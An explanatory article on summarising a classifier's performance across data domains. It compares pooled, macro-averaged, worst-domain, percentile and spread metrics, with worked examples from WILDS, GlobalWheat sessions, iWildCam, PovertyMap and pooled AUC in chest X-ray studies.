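# Pooled, macro-averaged, worst-domain and percentile accuracy: summarising how a model performs across many domains

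## Domains, distribution shift and the benchmarks behind the numbers

Researchers usually judge a classifier, a program that assigns labels to inputs, by its accuracy, the share of test examples it labels correctly. When the examples come from many hospitals, cameras, regions or users, the classifier has a separate accuracy on each source. A benchmark, a shared dataset with fixed scoring rules, usually reduces these to one number. Its designers can compute accuracy over all the examples pooled together, average the accuracies of the sources, or report the lowest of them or a low percentile. These figures can differ by twenty points or more for the same model. Designers can also measure how much accuracy varies between sources.

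In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 to recognise what a building or plot of land is used for, with 62 categories such as "shopping mall" and "road bridge". They then tested it at new locations, once with images from the same years and once with images from 2016 onwards. Accuracy over all test images was less than seven points lower on the later images, but accuracy on the African images fell from 69.1% to 32.3%. On the earlier images, the model had done better on Africa than on the test set as a whole, so those results did not identify Africa as a weak spot. Because few of the test images are African, the large drop there has little effect on pooled accuracy, which is therefore a poor guide to how well the model would map African land use.

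### Domains and two kinds of shift

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera, one region or one user. Koh and colleagues write the whole body of data as a mixture of domains. Let $P_d$ be the distribution of examples from domain $d$, and let $p_d$ and $q_d$ be that domain's share of the training data and of the test data. Then

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_d p_d P_d, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d P_d .$$

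Each $P_d$ stays fixed, and a distribution shift is a change in the shares $q_d$. A pooled score therefore depends on both the model and $q_d$, which often reflects only the number of examples collected at each site.

Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Koh and colleagues distinguish two ways in which each domain's share of the data can change between training and testing, and set a different goal for each.

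In domain generalization, the test domains do not occur in the training data. For example, a developer might train a tumour detector on slides from a few hospitals and then sell it to others. Koh and colleagues describe the usual goal as a low average error on the test distribution. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but in different proportions, and some may be rare. For example, an abusive-comment filter might be trained on comments about every religion that appears in the test data, but on far more comments about some than about others. The usual goal is a low maximum error across domains, so the model is scored on its worst domain.

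The pairing has some logic, but the definitions don't require it. Unseen test hospitals are a sample from a larger population of hospitals, so average accuracy across them can estimate the average for that population. Known subpopulations form a short, complete list, so a developer can take responsibility for performance on each one. But a hospital network that installs a detector at ten new sites faces unseen domains and still has good reason to worry about the worst of the ten.

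Many real problems combine unseen domains with known ones, as the satellite data do with unseen years and known regions. The collapse in accuracy on African images depended on both the region and the change in years. On images from the training years, accuracy varied much less from region to region, and Africa was among the best.

### What counts as in-distribution

How to interpret a drop from ID to OOD accuracy depends on how ID accuracy was measured. Researchers commonly measure it on data held back from the training domains. Koh and colleagues object that the two accuracies then come from different test data, so the drop can reflect a difference in difficulty as well as the shift. Their example is detecting wheat heads, the grain-bearing tips of the plants, in photographs of fields. Wheat is planted more densely in some regions, and tightly packed heads are harder to tell apart, so a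 model might score lower there even if all its training data came from those same fields.

Their remedy is to train a second model on the same total amount of data, but with examples from the test domains mixed in, and to score both models on the same test examples. The second model's accuracy is an in-domain reference, which shows a level that is achievable on that domain. On the satellite images, the second model recovered more than half of the lost worst-region accuracy, which suggests that the main cause was the shift rather than any intrinsic difficulty of the later images. The method needs labelled data from the test domains, and because the second model has to fit old and new domains at once, it may understate what a specialised model could reach.

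Where the domains are too small for such an experiment, Koh and colleagues use a cruder substitute. For their comment and product-review datasets, the "ID" entry is the model's average accuracy, and the "OOD" entry is its accuracy on the worst group or on a user near the bottom of the accuracy ranking. Both entries come from the same predictions on the same test set, so the "gap" is a difference between two summaries and does not measure the effect of moving to new data.

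### Accuracy on the line

One regularity helped a single pooled number to pass for a measure of robustness. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained about 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each as a point with its ID accuracy on one axis and its OOD accuracy on the other. For many pairs of datasets the points fell close to a straight line:

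$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}) + b .$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. More training data, longer training or different settings moved a model along the line and hardly ever off it. When $a$ is positive and the fit is tight, the model with the best ID accuracy is also the best choice under the shift, so a developer can select it without OOD data.

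Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this might happen. It has two classes with Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions, and the shift rescales the class means and the noise and also pushes the means in a random direction. When $d$ is large, a linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction will have a weight vector almost perpendicular to it, so the push hardly affects its accuracy. The rescaling affects all classifiers alike and so yields a line, with deviations that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. By the same argument, the linear relationship should fail under some other shifts, for instance those that change the shape of the noise as well as its size.

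The linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found no precise trend on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides whose test images come from a hospital absent from training. Models with nearly equal ID accuracy ranged from excellent to no better than guessing on those test images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant input features can make the correlation negative.

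On the satellite data, Miller and colleagues found the line for worst-region accuracy as well as pooled accuracy. A tight line with a positive slope determines the order of the models, but all of them could still perform unacceptably in the region that matters.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, showed that a strong positive trend between ID and OOD accuracy in pooled data can hide a negative trend on a large subset of the examples. They recorded which of up to several thousand models classified each OOD example correctly, then searched for subsets on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. They found large subsets of this kind on several benchmarks, in one case covering more than half of the usual test set, and checked them on models not used in the search. Random subsets kept the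 positive trend, and the most often misclassified examples showed almost no trend, so general difficulty does not explain the reversal. Because the subsets come from a search, they need not match any hospital or camera, which limits what can be learned from them about a particular site.

Reporting habits have changed slowly. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that industry leaderboards rarely break down scores by subgroup. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) describes two fake-news detectors that have nearly the same average accuracy but differ in their weakest domains.

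### The WILDS datasets and their official metrics

Koh and colleagues assembled WILDS, a collection of ten datasets, with specialists in each field. They kept datasets on which models trained in the standard way lost substantial accuracy under distribution shift and left out others on which the loss was small, so the collection is useful for studying such failures but not for estimating how common they are. Five of the datasets appear again below.

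| Dataset | Input | Label | Domain | Official metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat | Overhead photograph of a wheat field | Boxes around the wheat heads | Acquisition session: one place, time and sensor | Detection accuracy, averaged over sessions |
| FMoW | Satellite image | One of 62 building or land uses | Year and world region | Accuracy in the worst of five regions |
| PovertyMap | Satellite image of an African locality | Index of household asset wealth | Country, and urban or rural | Correlation of predicted with surveyed wealth, the lower of urban and rural |
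| CivilComments | Online comment | Toxic or not | Demographic identities the comment mentions | Lowest accuracy over 16 groups |
| Amazon | Text of a product review | One to five stars | Reviewer | Accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile |

In GlobalWheat, a domain generalization benchmark, models train on European fields and are tested on North American and Australian ones. Koh and colleagues average the per-session scores because some sessions have fewer than 20 images and one has 200, so a pooled score would mostly reflect the large sessions. They considered using the worst session's score but rejected it because some sessions are simply harder. This reasonable concern applies to all worst-domain scores.

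CivilComments involves only subpopulation shift. Its 16 groups come from eight identities, such as Muslim, female or Black, each split into toxic and non-toxic comments. Splitting by label can reveal unfairness that accuracy by identity alone would hide. For example, a filter could be equally accurate on comments about two identities, but its errors on one could be harmless comments flagged as toxic and its errors on the other toxic comments let through. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and comments that mention none belong to no group.

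The remaining three are hybrids. On FMoW, the dataset in the opening case, the official metric is meant to encourage similar accuracy across regions, including those with little data. PovertyMap's labels are numbers, so accuracy does not apply. Koh and colleagues score its urban and rural places separately because earlier work had found that much of a model's apparent success came from distinguishing between the two. The Amazon test set contains only reviewers absent from training, with 75 reviews each. Its tenth-percentile score is the accuracy that the model reaches or exceeds for 90% of reviewers. This convention comes from federated learning, in which a shared model is trained across many users' devices.

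The official score on iWildCam, another WILDS dataset, which contains wildlife photographs, is a macro average over animal species rather than cameras. The test set of Camelyon17, also part of WILDS, comes from a single hospital, so its pooled, macro-averaged and worst-hospital accuracies are equal.

### Training methods in the tables

Benchmark tables compare ways of training as well as ways of scoring. Six methods appear repeatedly:

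- ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is standard training: it minimises the average loss, a numerical penalty for errors, over all training examples and ignores domains.
- Group DRO, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of whichever training group currently has the highest.
- CORAL, correlation alignment, adds a penalty when the network's internal features have different means and covariances in different domains.
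- IRM, invariant risk minimisation, adds a penalty when the best linear classifier on top of those features differs from domain to domain.
- Fish, which a Stanford AI Lab article describes as matching gradients between domains, favours training steps that reduce the loss in several domains at once.
- LISA trains on blends of two examples, which either share a label and differ in domain or share a domain and differ in label.

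The groups a method uses in training may differ from those in the official score. On FMoW, Koh and colleagues trained group DRO with years as the groups, so it optimised for the worst year, while the official metric is accuracy in the worst region. On PovertyMap, they used countries as the groups, while the official score is the lower of the urban and rural results. In such cases, a poor result for group DRO is weak evidence against training for the worst case, because the worst case it was trained on differs from the one being scored.

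This leaves three questions about the summaries. Which summary shows that a model fails at a particular site? Which model scores best under each summary? What sort of model do developers end up with when they use one of these summaries to decide when to stop training, or which settings and algorithm to keep?

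## Five summaries worked out on 21 wheat-field sessions

Whether a summary reveals failure at one site depends on how much that site's accuracy counts in it, and each summary's formula fixes this exactly. Suppose that a test set contains $N$ examples from $D$ domains. Let $n_d$ be the number of examples from domain $d$, $w_d = n_d/N$ that domain's share of the examples, and $a_d$ the model's accuracy on them. Three of the summaries are then

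$$
\text{pooled} = \sum_d w_d\, a_d, \qquad \text{macro} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_d a_d, \qquad \text{worst} = \min_d a_d .
$$

Pooled accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of examples, so a domain with twice as many examples counts twice as much. The macro average gives every domain a weight of $1/D$. Worst-domain accuracy depends only on the domain with the lowest accuracy.

The weights in the pooled formula don't have to come from the test set. In *Benchmarking Multi-Domain Active Learning on Image Classification*, Li, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) studied programs that pick which images people should label next, so that a classifier learns from as few labels as possible. They measured accuracy on each domain separately and weighted the results by each domain's share of the unlabelled images. A developer who expects one hospital to supply 40% of future scans can give that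 hospital's accuracy a weight of 0.4, however few of its scans are in the test set.

Li and colleagues compared five labelling strategies, and a different one scored best on each of the three formulas when results were averaged over four datasets. Choosing the images for which the classifier's top two answers were closest in score, regardless of domain, gave the best pooled accuracy, 58.7%. Spreading the labels evenly over the domains gave the best macro average, 58.4%. Using the labels on the worst domain gave the best worst-domain accuracy, 52.5% against 48.9% for the strategy that ignored domains, but lowered pooled accuracy to 56.0%.

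Tenth-percentile accuracy is the highest value that at least 90% of the domains reach. With the accuracies sorted from the lowest, $a_{(1)}$, to the highest, $a_{(D)}$, it is $a_{(k)}$, where $k = \lfloor 0.1D \rfloor + 1$. For 21 domains, this is the third-lowest accuracy.

This number does not depend on how bad the domains below it are. A close relative, the mean of the worst tenth of domains, does. Pillutla, Laguel and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data*, use it to train shared models across many users' devices. They call it the superquantile, and in finance its name is conditional value at risk. They define it for losses, where the bad tail is the high one, but it carries over directly to low accuracies. When a tenth of the domains is not a whole number, the last domain counts for the remaining fraction. A tenth of 21 domains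 is 2.1, so

$$
\text{worst-tenth mean} = \frac{a_{(1)} + a_{(2)} + 0.1\,a_{(3)}}{2.1} .
$$

Pillutla and colleagues give a second reading of the same quantity, as a worst case over mixtures of the domains:

$$
\text{worst-tenth mean} = \min_{\pi} \sum_d \pi_d\, a_d \quad \text{where} \quad 0 \le \pi_d \le \frac{10}{D}, \quad \sum_d \pi_d = 1 .
$$

The superquantile is the pooled accuracy on the least favourable mix of the known domains in which no domain takes more than ten times an equal share. It equals the macro average when the tail includes every domain, and worst-domain accuracy when the tail includes only one. It is also more practical for training because it changes continuously, whereas the percentile of a finite list can stay flat while most of the accuracies change, which gives an optimiser no direction to follow.

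The remaining summaries measure spread:

$$
\text{variance} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_d \left(a_d - \text{macro}\right)^2, \qquad \text{gap} = \max_d a_d - \min_d a_d .
$$

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is easier to read because it is in accuracy points. Some researchers divide by $D-1$ instead of $D$. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents in three domains, does this and reports the standard deviation to show how much variation is missing from the pooled headline number. The choice of divisor changes the standard deviation by 22% with three domains and by less than 3% with 21.

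### Accuracy session by session

GlobalWheat is a good case for comparing these formulas because Koh and colleagues published the accuracy of their Europe-trained model on each of the 21 test sessions. The figures below cover 720 images, half of each session's images, because the other half was used to train a comparison model. Each accuracy is the mean of three training runs.

| Session | Country | Images | Accuracy (%) |
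|---|---|---|---|
| Terraref_2 | US | 53 | 16.0 |
| Terraref_1 | US | 72 | 17.9 |
| UQ_1 | Australia | 11 | 29.0 |
| UQ_11 | Australia | 42 | 33.5 |
| UQ_5 | Australia | 15 | 38.6 |
| UQ_10 | Australia | 53 | 39.6 |
| UQ_9 | Australia | 17 | 43.6 |
| UQ_8 | Australia | 21 | 46.5 |
| CIMMYT_1 | Mexico | 35 | 48.0 |
| KSU_4 | US | 30 | 48.7 |
| KSU_3 | US | 48 | 48.9 |
| KSU_2 | US | 50 | 52.7 |
| KSU_1 | US | 50 | 53.2 |
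| UQ_3 | Australia | 7 | 54.3 |
| CIMMYT_2 | Mexico | 39 | 58.2 |
| UQ_4 | Australia | 15 | 60.6 |
| UQ_7 | Australia | 9 | 62.8 |
| CIMMYT_3 | Mexico | 30 | 63.3 |
| UQ_6 | Australia | 15 | 71.9 |
| UQ_2 | Australia | 8 | 76.5 |
| Usask_1 | Canada | 100 | 77.1 |

Pooled accuracy is 47.9%, the macro average 49.6% and the median session 48.9%. All three suggest a model that is about half right. None of them hints at the two Terraref sessions, from Maricopa in Arizona, where accuracy is below 18%, even though more than one test image in six comes from there. (The Arizona images are also hard in themselves: the comparison model, which had seen images from the same sessions, stayed below 50% on both.)

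The lower-tail summaries are very different. Tenth-percentile accuracy is 29.0%, the worst-tenth mean is 17.5% and the worst session is 16.0%. The standard deviation is 16.4 points and the gap is 61.1 points. A reader who saw only the macro average and the standard deviation could still infer that some sessions lie far below 50%.

### Boxes, images and sessions

The accuracies in the table are themselves averages. The model draws boxes around the wheat heads it finds. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with a box drawn by an annotator is at least half of the area that the two cover together. For image $i$ of session $d$, let TP be the number of heads the model found, FN the number it missed and FP the number of boxes it drew where there was no matching head. Koh and colleagues then average twice, first over the images of a session and then over the sessions:

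$$
A_{di} = \frac{\text{TP}}{\text{TP}+\text{FN}+\text{FP}}, \qquad a_d = \frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i} A_{di}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_d a_d .
$$

The official score is therefore a macro average at two levels, first over the images in each session and then over the sessions. The pooled figure of 47.9% ignores sessions but still gives every image the same weight, whether it shows two wheat heads or eighty. One could also pool the boxes by adding up TP, FN and FP over the whole test set before dividing.

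These choices change how much each session counts. In the full test set, session UQ_2 has 39 wheat heads in 16 images, and UQ_10 has 8,629 heads in 106 images. Weighting sessions equally gives each 4.8% of the score. Weighting images equally gives 1.1% to UQ_2 and 7.4% to UQ_10, and weighting wheat heads equally gives them 0.06% and 12.9%. "Pooled" is therefore an incomplete description unless the benchmark's designers say what they pooled.

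### Why pooled and macro accuracy differ

Subtracting one formula from the other gives

$$
\text{pooled} - \text{macro} = \sum_d \left(w_d - \frac{1}{D}\right) a_d .
$$

The bracket is positive for domains with more examples than average and negative for the others. A negative difference therefore means larger domains tend to have lower accuracy. On the wheat data, the difference is −1.7 points. The ten sessions with more than the average of 34 images have a mean accuracy of 44.5%, compared with 54.2% for the eleven smaller ones.

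The brackets add up to zero, so subtracting the macro average from every $a_d$ leaves the sum unchanged. What results is $D$ times the covariance between a domain's share and its accuracy, and it splits into three factors:

$$
\text{pooled} - \text{macro} = \rho \cdot c \cdot s .
$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between domain size and accuracy, $c$ is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the accuracies. The two averages agree if the domains are the same size, if the model is equally accurate on all of them, or if size and accuracy are uncorrelated. For the wheat sessions, $\rho = -0.15$, $c = 0.68$ and $s = 16.4$. With a perfect correlation, the two averages would have differed by 11 points.

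Agreement between pooled and macro accuracy is thus weak evidence that a model does equally well everywhere. On the wheat data, the two agree largely by coincidence. Relative to the macro average, the two Arizona sessions, which are large and have low accuracy, lower the pooled score by 2.5 points. The Canadian session, Usask_1, is the largest and has the highest accuracy, and it raises the pooled score by 2.5 points. Without Usask_1, pooled accuracy would be 5.0 points below the macro average. Without the Arizona sessions, it would be 1.3 points above.

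### Setting a session to zero

The same weights determine how much a failure at one site lowers each average. If accuracy on domain $d$ falls by $x$ points, pooled accuracy falls by $w_d x$ and the macro average by $x/D$. Pooled accuracy therefore falls more than the macro average if the domain is larger than average, and less if it is smaller.

Suppose the model had failed completely on UQ_3, a session of seven images from one September day in Queensland, or instead on the 100 images of Usask_1, or on the two Arizona sessions, where it was already doing badly. The summaries would have changed as follows.

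| Summary (%, or points for spread) | As measured | UQ_3 at zero (7 images) | Usask_1 at zero (100 images) | Both Terraref sessions at zero (125 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 47.9 | 47.3 | 37.2 | 44.9 |
| Macro | 49.6 | 47.0 | 45.9 | 48.0 |
| Median | 48.9 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 48.9 |
| Tenth percentile | 29.0 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 29.0 |
| Worst-tenth mean | 17.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| Worst | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
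| Standard deviation | 16.4 | 19.5 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Gap | 61.1 | 77.1 | 76.5 | 77.1 |

Total failure on UQ_3 lowers pooled accuracy by half a point, which nobody would notice. It lowers the macro average by 2.6 points, five times as much, but the macro average already varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so a developer could easily attribute the drop to chance. Worst-session accuracy falls to zero, which makes the failure obvious.

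For Usask_1, by contrast, pooled accuracy falls more than the macro average, by 10.7 points compared with 3.7. A developer who watched only the macro average would see a similar loss in both cases, although the Usask_1 failure affects 14 times as many images. Worst-session accuracy, the tenth percentile and the worst-tenth mean cannot distinguish the two cases, because none of them depends on domain size.

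The percentile needs careful reading in both cases. It falls to 17.9%, the accuracy of Terraref_1, because the new zero moves each Arizona session up one place and makes Terraref_1 the third lowest. Nothing has changed in Terraref_1 itself.

When the two Arizona sessions fail completely, the tenth percentile does not change, because their scores were already below it and lowering them further has no effect. The worst-tenth mean falls from 17.5% to 1.4%. Within the tail, it reflects both how many domains are failing and how badly, so it is useful to report alongside the percentile.

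The standard deviation rises in all three cases, but more for the seven images of UQ_3 than for the 100 of Usask_1. High outliers increase the standard deviation just as low ones do. Usask_1 had the highest accuracy of all, so its collapse removes a high extreme while creating a low one.

Summaries that are sensitive to failure in small domains are also sensitive to chance there. In UQ_2, 88% of the images contain no wheat heads, and in UQ_3, 57% contain none. An empty image scores 100% if the model draws no boxes and 0% if it draws any. One stray box on an empty image lowers UQ_3's accuracy by 14.3 points, the macro average by 0.7 and pooled accuracy by 0.1. Across the three training runs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points on UQ_2, compared with 1.4 on Usask_1.

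If every image were equally noisy, the macro average over these 21 sessions would have a standard error 1.3 times that of pooled accuracy. It would be about as precise as a pooled score on 420 images, although the test set has 720.

### A contest that changed its metric

The organisers of the wheat data adopted the macro average after pooling had worked badly in a contest. The Global Wheat Challenge ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a data-science competition site, and drew more than 2,200 entrants. It was meant to find a detector that would work in new parts of the world, but it ranked entries by accuracy averaged over all test images. *Global Wheat Challenge 2020* (David, Ogidi and colleagues, 2021) lists 1,276 images for the four test domains, 994 of them from a single Japanese domain.

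David and colleagues rescored the entries with the mean of the domain accuracies, which they call "weighted accuracy" although it gives every domain the same weight. Entries with pooled scores between 0.65 and 0.70 now ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. The winner would have come third, the runner-up first and the ninth-placed entry second, while the third-placed entry would have dropped below 100th place. Some of this reordering has other causes. The new ranking used corrected labels, and the organisers had to rebuild Kaggle's scoring code, which alone was enough to reorder entries whose scores were so close. The wider range of scores is better evidence than the rank changes that pooling had hidden real differences between entries.

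The change of metric also affects which training techniques look useful. David and colleagues trained one type of detector with several kinds of data augmentation, altering the training images to make them more varied. Ordinary augmentation, which alters one image at a time, raised both scores by about five points. When they added Mixup, which blends two images into one, pooled accuracy was still 3.2 points higher than without any augmentation, but the macro average was 1.5 points lower. A contestant who tuned for the Kaggle score could have kept Mixup and ended up with a detector that did worse in a typical domain. David and colleagues report similar conclusions under both metrics, which is true of most rows in their table but not of the Mixup row.

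In *Global Wheat Head Dataset 2021*, David, Serouart and colleagues (2021) made the macro average official for the next contest. In 2020, a domain had been all the images from one place and sensor. They redefined it as a single acquisition session because wheat looks different as it ripens. One Queensland domain from 2020 became the six sessions UQ_1 to UQ_6.

Redefining domains this way changes some summaries even when every prediction stays the same. Merging the six Queensland sessions in the table again would leave 16 domains, with the merged one at 54.6% accuracy on 71 images. Pooled accuracy would remain 47.9%. The macro average would fall from 49.6% to 47.8%, because those six fairly successful sessions would count once instead of six times. Tenth-percentile accuracy would fall from 29.0% to 17.9%, because at least 15 of the 16 domains would have to reach it and UQ_1, which had set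 the 29.0% figure, would no longer be on the list.

Not all later users of the data have kept the session average. *FoMo4Wheat* (2025), which presents a general model for wheat images, scores wheat-head detection with conventional average precision. This measure usually ranks all the predicted boxes in a test set in one list, so it is a pooled score.

### Averaging over species instead of cameras

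The term "macro" causes confusion because many papers average over classes, the possible labels, and not over domains. The official score on the iWildCam wildlife photographs is of this kind. For each species $c$, Koh and colleagues count the correct identifications (TP), the false alarms (FP) and the missed animals (FN) over all test cameras together, and compute

$$
F_{1,c} = \frac{2\,\text{TP}_c}{2\,\text{TP}_c + \text{FP}_c + \text{FN}_c}, \qquad \text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} F_{1,c},
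$$

where $C$ is the number of species present in the test set. Their reason is that endangered species are rare in the photographs and often the most important to monitor. About a third of the images contain no animal at all, and a program that always answered "empty" would be right on those while its macro F1 would be close to zero.

Macro F1 averages over species but pools the data from all cameras. A model's failure at one camera can therefore have little effect on the score if the same species are common at other cameras. Averaging over cameras has the opposite weakness, since a model can miss a rare species everywhere with almost no drop in its score at any camera.

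The two can rank models differently, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaos Is a LADDER* when they reported both on iWildCam. Their method, LADDER, fits a separate classifier to each training camera and weights the classifiers by how closely a new camera's images resemble each training camera's. Its pooled accuracy was 61.7%, against 54.1% for a rival method, ARM-CML. The two methods' averages over cameras were nearly equal, at 50.0% and 49.5%, and ARM-CML had the higher macro F1, at 14.7 against 11.6. The contrast is sharper for a simplified LADDER that weights all its classifiers equally. It matched standard training on pooled accuracy and on the average over cameras, but its macro F1 was 4.5, against 11.2 for standard training.

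Jiang and colleagues averaged over only the 35 cameras with at least 50 test images. They describe accuracy at the worst camera as extremely brittle, since a few cameras have only a handful of images and one error can decide the score. A minimum size reduces this noise but also hides failures at sites with few images. On the wheat data, the same threshold would keep only 6 of the 21 sessions and lower the macro average to 42.8%.

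### When pooling is the better choice

Pooled accuracy can be computed without knowing which domain each example came from. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *NICO++*, make this their main argument for it. Their benchmark contains photographs of 80 kinds of object in settings such as grass or water. They report the macro average (which they call average accuracy), pooled accuracy (which they call overall accuracy) and the standard deviation across domains. They consider pooled accuracy more reasonable when the test data are a mixture of unknown domains, because accuracy can't then be computed for each domain. They also prefer it when different objects appear in different sets of domains, because a domain's accuracy would then partly reflect which objects occur in it.

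Pooling has two further advantages. If the test set has the same mix of domains as the data the model will be used on, pooled accuracy estimates the share of future examples the model will get right, which an operator needs to predict the total number of errors. It is also the more precise of the two averages when some domains are tiny, as in the wheat data, but neither advantage helps the people at a small site where the model fails.

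On the NICO++ data, the choice between pooled and macro accuracy hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues compared 16 training methods in two sets of experiments with four test domains each, and the two averages always differed by less than 0.2 points. Accuracies varied between domains by only one to four points, so the product $\rho \cdot c \cdot s$ would have been small even if domain size and accuracy were strongly linked.

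The standard deviation was more informative. In one of the two sets, it was 1.6 points for a method called MMLD and 3.1 points for standard training, while their pooled accuracies were almost equal, at 77.4% and 77.5%. MMLD raised accuracy on the worst domain from 73.3% to 76.3% but lowered it on the best domain from 81.0% to 76.5%.

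## Pooled correlation and AUC can measure differences between sites

Pooled accuracy is a weighted mean of the per-domain accuracies, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. Pooled correlation and AUC can fall outside the range of their per-domain values, because both depend on how examples compare with one another, and pooling adds comparisons between examples from different domains. A model can do well on those comparisons just by telling the domains apart, so its pooled score can be higher than its score in any single domain.

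### Poverty maps

This happens on PovertyMap, where the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and surveyed household wealth (1 for a perfect linear relationship, 0 for none). When Koh and colleagues tested ERM on countries absent from training, the correlation was 0.78 over all places, but 0.46 among rural places and 0.59 among urban ones.

The overall figure is higher than both because towns are richer than villages. Mean urban wealth on the index is above zero in every country in the data, and mean rural wealth is below zero in most. A model that recognises towns and predicts high values for them will usually rank a town and a village correctly, even if it can't tell which of two villages is poorer.

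A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Suppose that half the places are urban, and that within each group both predicted and true wealth have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $r$. Suppose also that the urban mean is $\delta$ higher than the rural mean, in the predictions as well as in reality. The difference in means adds $\delta^2/4$ to the covariance and to each variance, so

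$$
r_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{r + \delta^2/4}{1 + \delta^2/4} .
$$

With $r = 0.525$, midway between the rural and urban figures, a $\delta$ of 2.15 is enough to give a pooled correlation of 0.78. On the same true wealth values, a model that predicted one value for all towns and another for all villages would reach 0.73, although it could not rank any two villages.

The overall figure also understates how much worse the model performs in new countries. Koh and colleagues compared the model with an in-domain reference model trained on data from all the countries.

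| Training data | Overall | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries only | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| All countries | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The model that had not seen the test countries scored 0.05 lower overall but 0.14 lower in rural areas. This is probably because towns look different from villages almost everywhere, while the visible signs of a wealthy village vary from country to country. For example, a metal roof may indicate wealth in one country and poverty in another.

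None of the other training methods beat ERM on the official score, which is the lower of the urban and rural correlations. ERM reached 0.45, CORAL 0.44, IRM 0.43 and group DRO 0.39. The four overall correlations ranged only from 0.75 to 0.78.

Even the rural correlation of 0.46 is pooled, because each test set covers four or five countries. Mean wealth varies widely between countries, from about −0.4 to +0.8 on the index. The correlation among villages within a single country could be lower than 0.46, or higher if the model misjudges how rich whole countries are.

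### Two hospitals with different disease rates

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose hospitals A and B each test 100 patients, of whom 50 are sick at A and 10 at B. A model recognises only which hospital an image comes from. It gives every patient at A a score of 0.5 and every patient at B a score of 0.1. Pooling the patients produces 8,400 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient.

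| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Which patient scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2,500 | Tie |
| B | B | 900 | Tie |
| A | B | 4,500 | Sick patient |
| B | A | 500 | Healthy patient |

Within each hospital, the AUC is 0.5. Pooled, it is $(4{,}500 + 0.5 \times 3{,}400)/8{,}400 = 0.74$. In general, if hospital A has the higher disease rate and contributes a share $s$ of all sick patients and $h$ of all healthy ones, this model's pooled AUC is

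$$
\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(s - h) .
$$

If the hospitals have equal disease rates, $s$ equals $h$ and the advantage disappears.

Pooling can also give a low AUC to a model that ranks patients well at every hospital. Suppose a second model ranks the patients perfectly within each hospital, but gives every patient at B a higher score than any patient at A, perhaps because B's scanner produces brighter images. It correctly orders the 3,400 within-hospital pairs and the 500 pairs in the last row, but misorders the other 4,500. Its pooled AUC is 0.46, worse than guessing, although its AUC is 1 at both hospitals. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) warns that inconsistent rankings between groups can lower the overall AUC in this way.

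Both results follow from an identity that Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, sets out:

$$
\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}} .
$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of positive–negative pairs in which both examples come from the same domain. $\text{AUC}_{\text{within}}$ is calculated on those pairs and $\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$ on the rest. In the hospital example, $\lambda$ is 0.40. If $D$ domains have equal sizes and disease rates, $\lambda$ is $1/D$, so with 50 such hospitals, 98% of the pairs would compare patients from different hospitals.

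### Pneumonia in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found nearly the same situation in real data. They trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% of images were labelled as pneumonia, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were. Most of the Mount Sinai images showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling software there also counted cases a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. They used X-rays from Indiana as an external test.

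| Model | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Trained on Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Trained on both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Ranking by hospital alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | – |

Ranking the images by hospital alone gave a pooled AUC of 0.861, and the formula above gives 0.86 from the published disease rates. Training on images from both hospitals raised the pooled AUC to 0.931, but within each hospital the new network was no better than one trained only on that hospital's images, apart from a negligible AUC gain of 0.003 at Mount Sinai.

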